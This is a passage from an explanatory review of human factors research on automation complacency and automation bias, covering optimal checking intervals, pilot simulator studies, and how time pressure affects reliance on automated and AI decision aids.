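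Checking then costs *c*/*T* per minute. A failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes and costs *LT*/2. With *f* failures per minute, the total is

cost per minute = *c*/*T* + *fLT*/2

The first term falls as checks become less frequent and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to *T*, −*c*/*T*² + *fL*/2, equal to zero gives the best interval:

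*T* = √(2*c*/(*fL*))

In an invented example, *c* is 1, *f* is 0.01 (one failure in 100 minutes) and *L* is 2. The best interval is √(2/0.02) = √100, or 10 minutes. If other tasks raise *c* to 4, the best interval becomes √(8/0.02) = √400, or 20 minutes. An operator who kept checking every 10 minutes would catch failures sooner, but the total loss would be 0.5 per minute instead of 0.4, because the extra checks would take more from the other tasks than the earlier catches saved.

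| Situation (invented numbers, *L* = 2) | Cost of a check | Failures per minute | Best interval | Average time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 1 | 0.01 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Heavy load | 4 | 0.01 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Light load, more reliable system | 1 | 0.0025 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Heavy load, more reliable system | 4 | 0.0025 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |

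The operators in all four rows are equally conscientious, but the one in the last row takes four times as long as the one in the first to notice a failure. An accident investigator who saw only the 20-minute delay might well call the operator in the last row complacent.

Researchers in other fields have reached similar conclusions. Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, built an economic model of people who plan ahead for different situations but can process only limited information. It predicts that they will be unprepared for improbable situations, particularly when the right action then is unrelated to the right action in normal times. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system is often in that position. Jokinen (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, similarly models drivers as making the best use of limited resources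 under uncertainty when they divide their attention between the road and a task in the car.

### What the calculation explains and where it fails

The formula accounts for the two main findings about monitoring. A higher workload makes each check more of a burden, and a more reliable system makes a check less likely to find an error, so busy people with reliable systems should check least. The formula also fits the Berlin result that students skipped steps more often when checking a diagnosis took more work. In a queue of cases awaiting review, the burden of a check also includes the delay to every case behind it.

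Because the formula contains a square root, the best interval changes less than proportionally with each quantity. A system has to become four times as reliable before the best interval doubles. Moderate misjudgements also do little harm. An operator under light load who thinks the system fails a quarter as often as it does will check every 20 minutes instead of every 10, which raises the total cost by 25%. An operator who thinks failures are a hundred times rarer than they are will check every 100 minutes, which raises the total cost to about five times the minimum.

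One limit of Moray and Inagaki's defence of operators is that a person can follow the best checking schedule for the system they believe they have and still check far too little for the real one. The formula doesn't explain where such beliefs come from. Most of the students who had only heard that the spacecraft's aid might miss a fault behaved as if it wouldn't, until it missed one.

It also cannot explain why people miss failures they are looking at, because it assumes that every check works. Changing the interval would not have helped the 11 students who called up all the necessary readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. We could add a probability that a check succeeds, but we would still need to explain why that probability falls.

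The 1993 results are also hard to reconcile with the formula. People with constant and alternating software had the same average number of failures over the session and the same other tasks, so the formula gives them the same interval between checks, but their detection rates differed widely. Perhaps people check more often when they are unsure how reliable a system is, because each check also helps them judge its reliability, a benefit the formula leaves out. The formula also predicts that people with the less reliable constant software would have checked almost twice as often as those with the more reliable version, but those two small groups showed no such difference in detection.

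The best checking schedule also depends on how long a fault stays visible. If a fault disappears after ten seconds, as it did in that experiment, a late check has no value. Suppose that every missed fault causes the same loss. The best policy is then to glance every ten seconds if the expected benefit of a glance outweighs the loss from making it, and never to glance otherwise. The best amount of checking can therefore be the same at two levels of reliability, provided that glances are worthwhile at both.

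*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed Moray and Inagaki's challenge by calculating the best strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task, which was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the researchers applied the model to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. Their monitoring was therefore worse than optimal, which Moray and Inagaki's objection alone can't explain. But it became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have moved it away from the optimum. The researchers concluded that complacency was not the reason for the poor results. People may instead have been learning a difficult schedule.

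### The attentional model and the role of trust

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a broader account in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In their model, a person's potential for complacency depends on features of the automation, such as its reliability and consistency, and on the person's attitudes and condition. This potential affects behaviour mainly when other tasks compete for attention. The person then attends less to the automated process, either sampling less information or processing it less carefully. This does no harm until the automation fails, when the person may make an omission or commission error.

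Two feedback loops link these outcomes to later behaviour. When someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, they become more likely to skip the next one, which other researchers call learned carelessness. They become more careful when they notice the automation fail. This second loop should be much stronger, because a single failure is more memorable than another uneventful hour, but reliable automation rarely triggers it.

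The model's main strength is that it covers both kinds of inattention found in Berlin and explains why load and apparently dependable automation have to occur together. But it is harder to test than the checking formula, which gives a definite interval for any set of costs. The model has no unit for complacency potential. One of its loops reduces checking and another increases it, so it could fit almost any change over time unless researchers measured the strength of each loop separately.

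Manzey and colleagues tried to do so in their second experiment, with mixed results. As predicted, trust rose while the aid worked, dropped sharply after one wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But the students' checking did not follow their trust. Those who had seen an early failure kept checking almost everything after their trust had returned, and those who had not seen one didn't check less as their trust rose. The students were also no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five.

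Both groups checked more than 90% of the necessary readings throughout, so a gradual change would have been hard to detect. In Bailey's work, people who reported more trust in automation were worse at monitoring, which suggests some connection between trust and monitoring. Still, an employer who wanted to know whether operators were checking an aid would learn more from a record of their checks than from asking whether they trusted it.

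### Does complacency explain anything?

Some safety researchers think the field should abandon the concept of complacency. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, a familiar label that looks like an explanation. People define it with other labels, such as overconfidence or contentment, instead of breaking it down into measurable processes. Almost any accident can then serve as an example of it, and no evidence could count against it. Dekker and David Woods had earlier made related criticisms of research on automation.

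Critics of the term "complacency" can find many examples in accident reports. Aerossurance's *Complacency* recounts that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, raises the possibility that investigators were using complacency as a convenient label. In one near miss, near Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back along an open line after lunch because they had done the same earlier without trouble. That account already covers what the team did and why it seemed safe, so calling it complacency adds a judgement but no further cause.

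Moray and Inagaki objected to the judgement too. They wrote that to call an operator complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. If one person must watch more displays than anyone could, that person will miss some failures, however hard they try.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three concepts that Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel had dismissed: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers could measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and that each was distinct from performance. This distinction is crucial because an explanation of poor performance is circular if the poor performance is the only evidence for it.

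The reply works for complacency only when researchers have measured checking directly. Saying that an operator missed a failure because of complacency is circular if the missed failure is the only sign of complacency. Students who later accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked 49% of the relevant readings, while those who rejected it had checked 89%. This comparison is not circular, because the experimenters recorded the checking before the aid went wrong. Such findings can also contradict predictions about complacency, and some did. For instance, the students' necessary checks did not decline with experience, although a simple theory of complacency predicts that they would.

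The explanation for missed targets also affects the remedy. Alberdi (2009) warns that designers who blame missed targets on complacency, meaning that operators hand over their responsibility to the computer, may assume that this is the main risk. They might then tell operators to check more. That could help someone who skips readings, but in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had already made every necessary check.

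## Pilots who followed wrong advice

In simulators, many airline pilots have followed wrong advice that their instruments did not support. The students in the Berlin experiments had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong diagnosis, but pilots have years of training, and in a real emergency their own lives depend on the decision.

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews a simulated engine emergency. The automated information indicated that one engine was badly damaged, but the ordinary instruments pointed to the other. Of the pilots with an automated checklist, 75% followed its wrong advice, while 25% of those with a paper checklist made the same mistake.

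The experimenters also compared crews who read the steps from a checklist with crews who performed them from memory. They concluded that working from memory, like the automated checklist, discourages people from gathering information. Memorised steps don't come from a computer, so deference to computers can't be the whole explanation. Any procedure that lets people act without consulting the instruments might have a similar effect.

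### Three possible causes

In 1996, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who did much of this research, proposed three reasons for automation bias, in which people let an aid's output replace their own search for information.

One reason people follow automated advice is that it saves effort. People tend to settle for the easiest way of reaching a decision that seems good enough, and an aid offers a ready-made answer. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1994 experiment in which a flight-planning tool suggested a route early on. The suggestion swayed pilots even when the software's inadequate model of the situation had produced a poor route.

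People may also treat the machine as an authority, believing that it knows more or analyses better than they do. Sometimes rules give it that authority by requiring pilots to put ground-proximity and collision-avoidance warnings ahead of other information.

The third reason is that people share responsibility with the machine as they would with a colleague. Members of a group often try less hard than they would alone. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone.

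Of the three reasons, the wish to save effort should grow most clearly with workload, because each check takes attention from something else. The tendency to share responsibility might grow too, since someone with several tasks has more reason to divide them up and leave one to the aid. There is no obvious reason why the number of tasks would change a person's belief in the machine's authority, although someone with no time to check may act on a belief they would otherwise have tested.

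An experiment that gave people the same wrong advice under light and heavy loads could help separate these explanations. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues mostly held load constant and varied the aid, the instructions or the size of the crew. Their results show that people rely too much on aids in busy settings, but do not prove that being busy is the cause.

### The false engine-fire alert

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the alerting system's warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported a fire that no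 other indicator confirmed. All the pilots shut down the engine, which was working normally.

Shutting down the engine could still have been reasonable. An airliner can fly with one engine off, and ignoring a real fire could be disastrous, so a pilot might notice that the other indicators were normal and still choose to shut it down. The Denver crew who aborted their takeoff after a false stall warning had a similar defence.

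But the pilots' memories suggest that few of them reasoned this way. Afterwards, 67% recalled at least one confirming sign of fire that had not been there. They may have misread normal readings, or never looked and later remembered what they would expect to see in a fire. Either way, they were not knowingly overruling their instruments. Some of the Berlin students misreported their readings in a similar way.

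Mosier and colleagues named this effect "phantom memory" and found it again in two-person crews in 2001. Two crews in that study left the engine running, and both knew that no other indicator showed a fire. Phantom memories also make accidents harder to investigate. A pilot who sincerely recalls cross-checking an alert may never have done so, and a recording of the instruments would not show whether the pilot looked at them.

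The more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors, perhaps because they had spent longer using equipment that seldom failed.

### The same events with and without an aid

Every pilot in the 1998 study had the alerting system, so the study could not show how many would have made mistakes without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this with 80 students, only half of whom had an aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

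All the students did three tasks at once. They kept a moving target aligned using a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if a student didn't respond. Over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each, the map and gauges showed 100 events. The aid announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave six wrong directives. The experimenters told students that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

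Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong directives. Only one student rejected all six wrong directives, and 23% followed every one.

Overall, though, the students with the aid did better. The table breaks down the average scores. The figure for unaided students on the last six events was calculated by subtraction.

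| Aid's output | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Silent when it should have spoken | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained the students about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost them about six when it failed. This works out at a gain of 0.13 per correct output and a loss of 0.52 per failure. If students behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the gains and losses would balance when

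0.13*r* = 0.52(1 − *r*)

or when *r* is about 80%. This aid was right 88% of the time, so it helped on average. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for buttons in a laboratory but not for engines.

### Evidence about the three causes

The students underestimated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Too much trust in its overall reliability therefore can't explain why so many followed it, especially as they knew that the gauges were never wrong.

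A questionnaire gives some support to the idea of shared responsibility. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors. But the students answered after the experiment, so those who had followed the aid throughout might have been describing their behaviour rather than its cause.

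There is less evidence that students followed wrong directives to save effort. Students with the aid found the experiment as difficult as those without it and reported the same effort. They were also no better at tracking, the task that needed the most attention, so any attention they saved by not checking did not show up there. Students who found the tasks less difficult made more commission errors, the reverse of what we would expect if people followed wrong directives because they felt overwhelmed. But following directives may have made the tasks feel easier, so this doesn't rule out an effect of load.

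Skitka then tested whether people fail to look at other information or look at it and discount it. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied, as did the risk, with the airport either near or far away. On average, the students showed no preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, regardless of the risk.

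Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't check the evidence, and that they would weigh it sensibly if they saw it. Most of the Berlin results agree with this. However, the students in the scenario study didn't have to fly an aircraft at the same time, and the experimenters told them exactly how reliable each source was. A busy pilot who sees both readings might weigh them less well.

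### Icing, when there was little time to check

A pilot who receives a false fire alert can check the other engine indicators. Ice is harder to check for. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing an ice warning system, surveyed 386 regional airline pilots and found that 93% relied mainly on sight to detect ice. But pilots can't see the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) from the cockpit, and at night they may not see much of the main wings either.

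Pilots also need to know where the ice is. If the main wing stalls, the usual recovery is to lower the nose and add power. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops, and the pilot generally has to pull back and retract the flaps. The right response to one stall can therefore make the other worse, and a pilot on approach has little height in which to correct a mistake.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two versions of an aid for in-flight icing with 27 commercial pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

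Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, about 18% with correct advice and about 89% with wrong advice. Wrong advice therefore raised the chance of a stall by about 59 percentage points, while correct advice lowered it by about 12, so it took roughly five correct outputs to make up for each wrong one.

If these rates held for all the icing encounters, the expected stall rate with an aid of reliability *r* would be

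stall rate = 0.18*r* + 0.89(1 − *r*)

At 70% reliability this is about 39%, which is worse than flying without the aid. It falls to the unaided figure of 30% only when *r* reaches about 83%. Wickens and Dixon put the point at which an aid begins to help between 56% and 84%, so 83% is close to the top of their range, and the students' figure of 80% is also within it. The break-even point depends heavily on how much damage wrong advice does, and here a wrong response could cause the stall that the pilot was trying to avoid.

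The experimenters also varied how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on. Icing that began late might have left pilots less time, but these three stall rates compare wrong, correct and no advice. They show how badly wrong advice can turn out when people have to act quickly, but not how much better the same pilots would have done with more time.

### Stating a condition or commanding an action

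With a status display, the pilot has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is handling. A command display removes that step. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm with a command display than with a status display, and also did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They therefore suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

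However, an attempt to replicate the difference between the displays failed. Each group had only nine pilots, so a few who handled icing unusually well or badly could have produced the difference. When the information was wrong, pilots performed worse with either display than without one, so naming the condition instead of the action is at best a partial safeguard.

Bragg and colleagues draw a more flexible conclusion from the same experiment. They suggest command displays for urgent problems, even though pilots will sometimes take the wrong action, and status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious. Their example of an urgent problem is a stall, but a wrong action during a stall near the ground is also very serious, so their advice supports both types of display in the situation they tested.

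Another approach is to tell pilots how far to trust each piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest had a continually updated display of the system's confidence in its own performance. Pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

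A drop in the system's confidence on a particular approach helps a pilot identify wrong advice in a way that an overall reliability figure of 70% can't, but only if the system's confidence tends to fall when it is wrong. An aid that showed equal confidence in its mistakes would give people another reason to accept them. The experiment had no group without an aid, so it doesn't show whether the confidence display made pilots safer than they would have been on their own.

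### Partners, warnings and accountability

Airliners have two pilots, and Skitka tested whether a second person catches what the first one misses. In the study, 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, did the same tracking, map and gauge tasks as before. Pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Overall, participants missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54% of its wrong directives.

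The co-pilot in each pair was also busy. Besides helping to monitor, co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The experiment therefore shows that adding a partner with other duties doesn't help much. A partner with nothing else to do might have caught more errors, but Skitka didn't vary the co-pilots' workload to test this.

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed 43% of the wrong directives, while students who had learned only that they could check followed 64%. Telling students that they must check made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every directive. None of these measures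 reduced omission errors.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They did not prevent it here, but explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third. That is a large benefit for a measure that takes so little effort, if it lasts beyond a short experiment.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that their 181 participants made fewer errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when held accountable for speed. This matters for employers who measure how quickly staff clear alerts, because accountability for speed gives people no extra reason to check. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of load either, because accountability changes what people try to achieve rather than how much they have to do.

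The results for professionals were weaker. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on the airline pilots in the 1998 study, it had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found the same relationship among students in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996). Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots may also gain little from an experimenter's reminder because they are already responsible for their passengers.

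### Pilots who reported high workload

Mosier and colleagues wrote in 2017 that high workload "may exacerbate" automation bias. They cited experiments in which air transport pilots used a planning aid that sometimes lacked important information. Dorneich, Dudley and colleagues found in *Interaction of Automation Visibility and Information Quality in Flight Deck Information Automation* that when information was missing and pilots reported high workload, the pilots chose the aid's top plan even though it was not the best.

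Showing pilots more about how the aid worked did not solve the problem. *Evaluation of Information Quality and Automation Visibility in Information Automation*, an earlier report on the research, found that pilots had trouble detecting poor information even with the most informative display. Dorneich and colleagues also warn that extra explanations take time and attention to read. Confidence displays could have the same drawback.

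This is the most direct evidence about load in these cockpit studies, but pilots reported their own workload, and it may not have caused their choices. A confusing situation could have made pilots feel busy and also made the best plan harder to recognise. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to give people the same decision with different amounts of other work or time, as some have done by limiting the time for screening luggage or identifying targets from a drone.

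## Time limits in luggage screening, drone target detection and AI-assisted tasks

Experiments that give people less time for the same task with the same aid have had mixed results. In some, hurried people follow the aid more and do better when it is good. In others, they gain nothing or become less willing to take advice. Much of the difference comes from how accurate the aid is compared with a hurried person, and from whether people see its advice before or after forming their own view.

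### Searching for targets from a drone

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid that gave its own diagnosis. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People depended more on the aid when they had less time. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, but worsened it when the aid was not.

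The improvement is surprising, because people usually make more mistakes when they rush. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a related experiment by Rice and Keller, which suggests that extra time mainly gave people the chance to overrule good advice. With enough time, they tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid and were less accurate than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed the recommendations and did as well or better.

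Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might therefore be a way to stop people underusing highly reliable aids, though an employer would first need to know that the aid was reliable.

The 2013 experiment varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped mainly when they were hard to find. This makes sense if people in a hurry can still find easy targets, because they then gain little from the aid. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010), an experiment on planning missile strikes, was also based on the expectation that hurried people rely on automation.

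### Screening a bag in 4.5 or 9 seconds

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, from the Berlin group behind the spacecraft experiments, found no such benefit in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids: The Impact of Time Pressure* (2020). Participants screened X-rays of luggage with a highly reliable aid, a less reliable aid or no aid. Each had 9 seconds to inspect some bags and 4.5 seconds for others.

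In one luggage-screening experiment, people who had an automated aid saw its advice before inspecting the bag. People performed worse under the shorter time limit whether or not they had the aid. The time limit didn't affect the aid's accuracy, so anyone who always copied its advice would have done equally well under both limits. People with the aid must therefore still have been deciding many cases for themselves, with too little time to do it well.

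In a separate experiment, people inspected each bag before seeing the advice, then gave a final answer. This time, the deadline hurt performance only among those without an aid. Perhaps people who have just rushed an inspection know what they didn't have time to check, and follow the advice when they are unsure about a bag. People who see the advice first may instead spend their few seconds trying to confirm it.

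Neither experiment showed improvement under time pressure, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice comes after the person's assessment.

Their later work casts doubt on that condition. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people looked for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure made them worse at telling images with a target from those without one, unless they had a highly reliable aid. People with the aid also searched less of the image, so they must have had its advice before they finished searching. An aid can therefore protect people from the effects of time pressure even if they get its advice before reaching their own view. But people using the aid never did as well as the aid alone, with or without time pressure.

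### What hurried screeners leave unsearched

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded which parts of each bag people inspected. The 45 novices in their analysis saw each whole X-ray for a fifth of a second. The image then went grey, and they moved a small window over it with the mouse to look for a gun or knife. Some people had 10 seconds per bag and others had 5. Each person worked half the time with an aid that was right in 85% of cases and half the time without it.

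People who had 10 seconds to screen a bag were right about 90% of the time, compared with 84% for those who had 5 seconds. Those with 5 seconds moved the viewing window faster, but when a bag contained no weapon they still uncovered less of it before deciding, so they accepted less evidence that the bag was safe.

People with less time also relied more on habit. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people were equally accurate wherever the weapon was. With 5 seconds, they were about five percentage points more accurate when it was in its usual place. Looking there first is a good use of limited time if weapons turn up at random, but a smuggler who knew the habit could exploit it.

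The aid also led people to stop searching sooner when there was no weapon. But Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people depended on it more with 5 seconds than with 10. They suggest that the much tighter time limits in Rice's experiments may have left people no choice but to depend on the aid. They also point out that their aid was no better than most of the people using it, who scored 88% without it and 86% with it.

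That second point also makes extra reliance hard to detect. Hurried people were right about 84% of the time and the aid 85%, so someone who switched to copying every answer would have gained only about one percentage point. They would have missed far fewer weapons, though. The aid gave many false alarms but missed only one weapon in 30, whereas people with 5 seconds missed about 15%. By following every alarm, they would have caught nearly all the weapons but also stopped about a quarter of the harmless bags. An airport might well accept those extra stops, but overall accuracy would barely improve because it counts every mistake equally.

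Some of those misses may also come from the experiment's rules. When people ran out of time, the experimenters recorded a "no weapon" answer, which could add misses but not false alarms. A real screener who needed more time could stop the belt.

### Advice as evidence and advice as a trigger

People who accept automated advice may take it into account while studying the display or let it decide the answer. Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, tried to tell these apart in a task where people had to spot conflicts between aircraft. They compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time, but did not vary the time available.

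Compared with working without an aid, people were more accurate when the advice was right and made more errors when it was wrong. When they gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matching cases without an aid. The more reliable aid affected both their answers and their speed more strongly.

The researchers then fitted an evidence accumulation model to the answers and response times. In these models, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person responds when the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. People mostly used the 75% aid as an advisor, which means they still had to gather the evidence from the aircraft on the screen. They treated the 95% aid's advice as evidence in itself, so it could act as a trigger, bringing an answer to the threshold with little evidence from the display. People who did this more also reported more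 trust in the 95% aid.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a deadline could make a trigger more dangerous. Suppose the display adds 2 units of evidence per second to the right answer and 1 to the wrong one, and wrong advice gives the wrong answer a 4-unit head start.

| Person | Threshold | Right answer gets there in | Wrong answer gets there in | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
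| Unhurried | 10 units | 5 seconds | 6 seconds | Right |
| Hurried | 6 units | 3 seconds | 2 seconds | Wrong |

Both people would have answered correctly without the advice, but the hurried person makes an error with it that the unhurried person avoids, even though both give the advice the same weight. Overreliance can therefore increase under time pressure without an increase in trust. The example also suggests why the order of advice matters, since advice can't bias a person's starting point if they have already reached an answer.

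### Explaining the aid's reasoning

If hurried people accept wrong advice because they can't gather enough evidence, showing them the aid's reasoning might help. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for each mission.

People used the advice less accurately and rated their workload as higher when they had 12 seconds. A more transparent aid made them more accurate and increased their trust in it, but it did not offset the effect of the deadline. Hurried people may not have had time to take in all of the aid's explanation, a drawback that Dorneich and colleagues warned about.

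### AI help before or after a first answer

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles to compare AI advice shown before and after people answered. Each puzzle showed a sick alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the participant had to prescribe a medicine. One group saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. A third group got a random mixture of both kinds of help and no help, and a fourth group had no AI.

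The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. An inferior medicine scored half a point, so the AI's average score was 0.70. The researchers counted people as overreliant when they gave the same wrong or inferior answer as the AI.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers on the screen. When advice came first, people followed 51% of the poor recommendations without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who had worked against a timer kept up the pace after it disappeared, so the untimed shifts were a poor comparison. Other experiments that switch the same people between relaxed and hurried work may underestimate the effect of time pressure for the same reason.

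In the second experiment, 316 people each completed a single 20-minute session, either with two timers throughout or with none. One timer counted down the session, and the other showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which people could exceed.

| Help | Timers | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
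| Advice first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, people with timers followed considerably more of its poor recommendations than people without timers. But seeing the advice first also raised their average score more, by 0.23 compared with 0.11 for people without timers, because people working without the AI did much worse when hurried.

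Whether to show advice first depends on how serious a mistake would be. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first scored about 1.08 points per minute (average score divided by average time), compared with about 0.83 for those who answered before seeing it. Showing the advice first is therefore better in a job that rewards the number of cases handled. If accepting a wrong recommendation could kill a patient, having people answer first is worth the extra 14 seconds.

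### People prone to overreliance

Swaroop and colleagues split participants into halves by how often they followed poor recommendations. The half that followed them less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. The other half did not significantly outscore both. With timers, for example, they outscored people without AI but not the AI alone.

This is partly circular, because someone who copies fewer wrong answers will usually score higher. The researchers therefore also sorted people by their behaviour in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten. The pattern was largely the same, so overreliance was fairly stable, at least over 20 minutes. Personality questionnaires given beforehand predicted it only weakly, so an employer would learn more from watching someone handle a few dozen cases.

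On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants prone to overreliance scored about 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. A system could therefore ask only people prone to overreliance to answer first, and only on hard cases. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of the group that received a mixture of help, so it needs a separate test.

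### Which answer a deadline favours

Swaroop and colleagues limited the time for the whole decision, but a deadline can come before or after the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes two experiments with apparently opposite results. Rastogi and others showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and found that people moved away from wrong predictions more when they had more time. Cao and others asked people to give their own answer first, and found that having more time made them more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation.

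Both results fit the idea that people short of time keep the answer they already have. A deadline increases reliance when the aid's answer comes first, while a deadline on revising reduces it when people's own answer comes first. Cao and others also shortened the time before the first answer, which Swaroop and colleagues report had no consistent effect on reliance. Rieger and Manzey's luggage task with late advice shortened this earlier stage, the inspection, so people could still use the advice to correct a hasty first impression.

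Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews. In one condition, people had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn a 50-cent bonus. They took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 without a limit, so they rushed more than they needed to.

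When the AI gave an explanation, people under the time limit switched less often from a wrong answer to correct advice, and also kept a right answer less often when the advice was wrong. This suggests that they had become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith attribute the pattern to greater reliance on the AI, but greater reliance alone would have led people to accept more good advice as well as more bad. The evidence for either change is weak, because time pressure did not predict either measure of reliance in the statistical models, though it did predict lower accuracy.

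### Higher stakes instead of less time

People also feel under pressure when a mistake would be costly, but this tends to slow them down. In another condition of the same experiment, people lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Their accuracy changed little, and the threat of losing money did less harm than the time limit.

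Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes can increase overreliance. The 52 participants in the analysis diagnosed a made-up bone disease in cartoon creatures, with help from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The higher-stakes group took longer over each case but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

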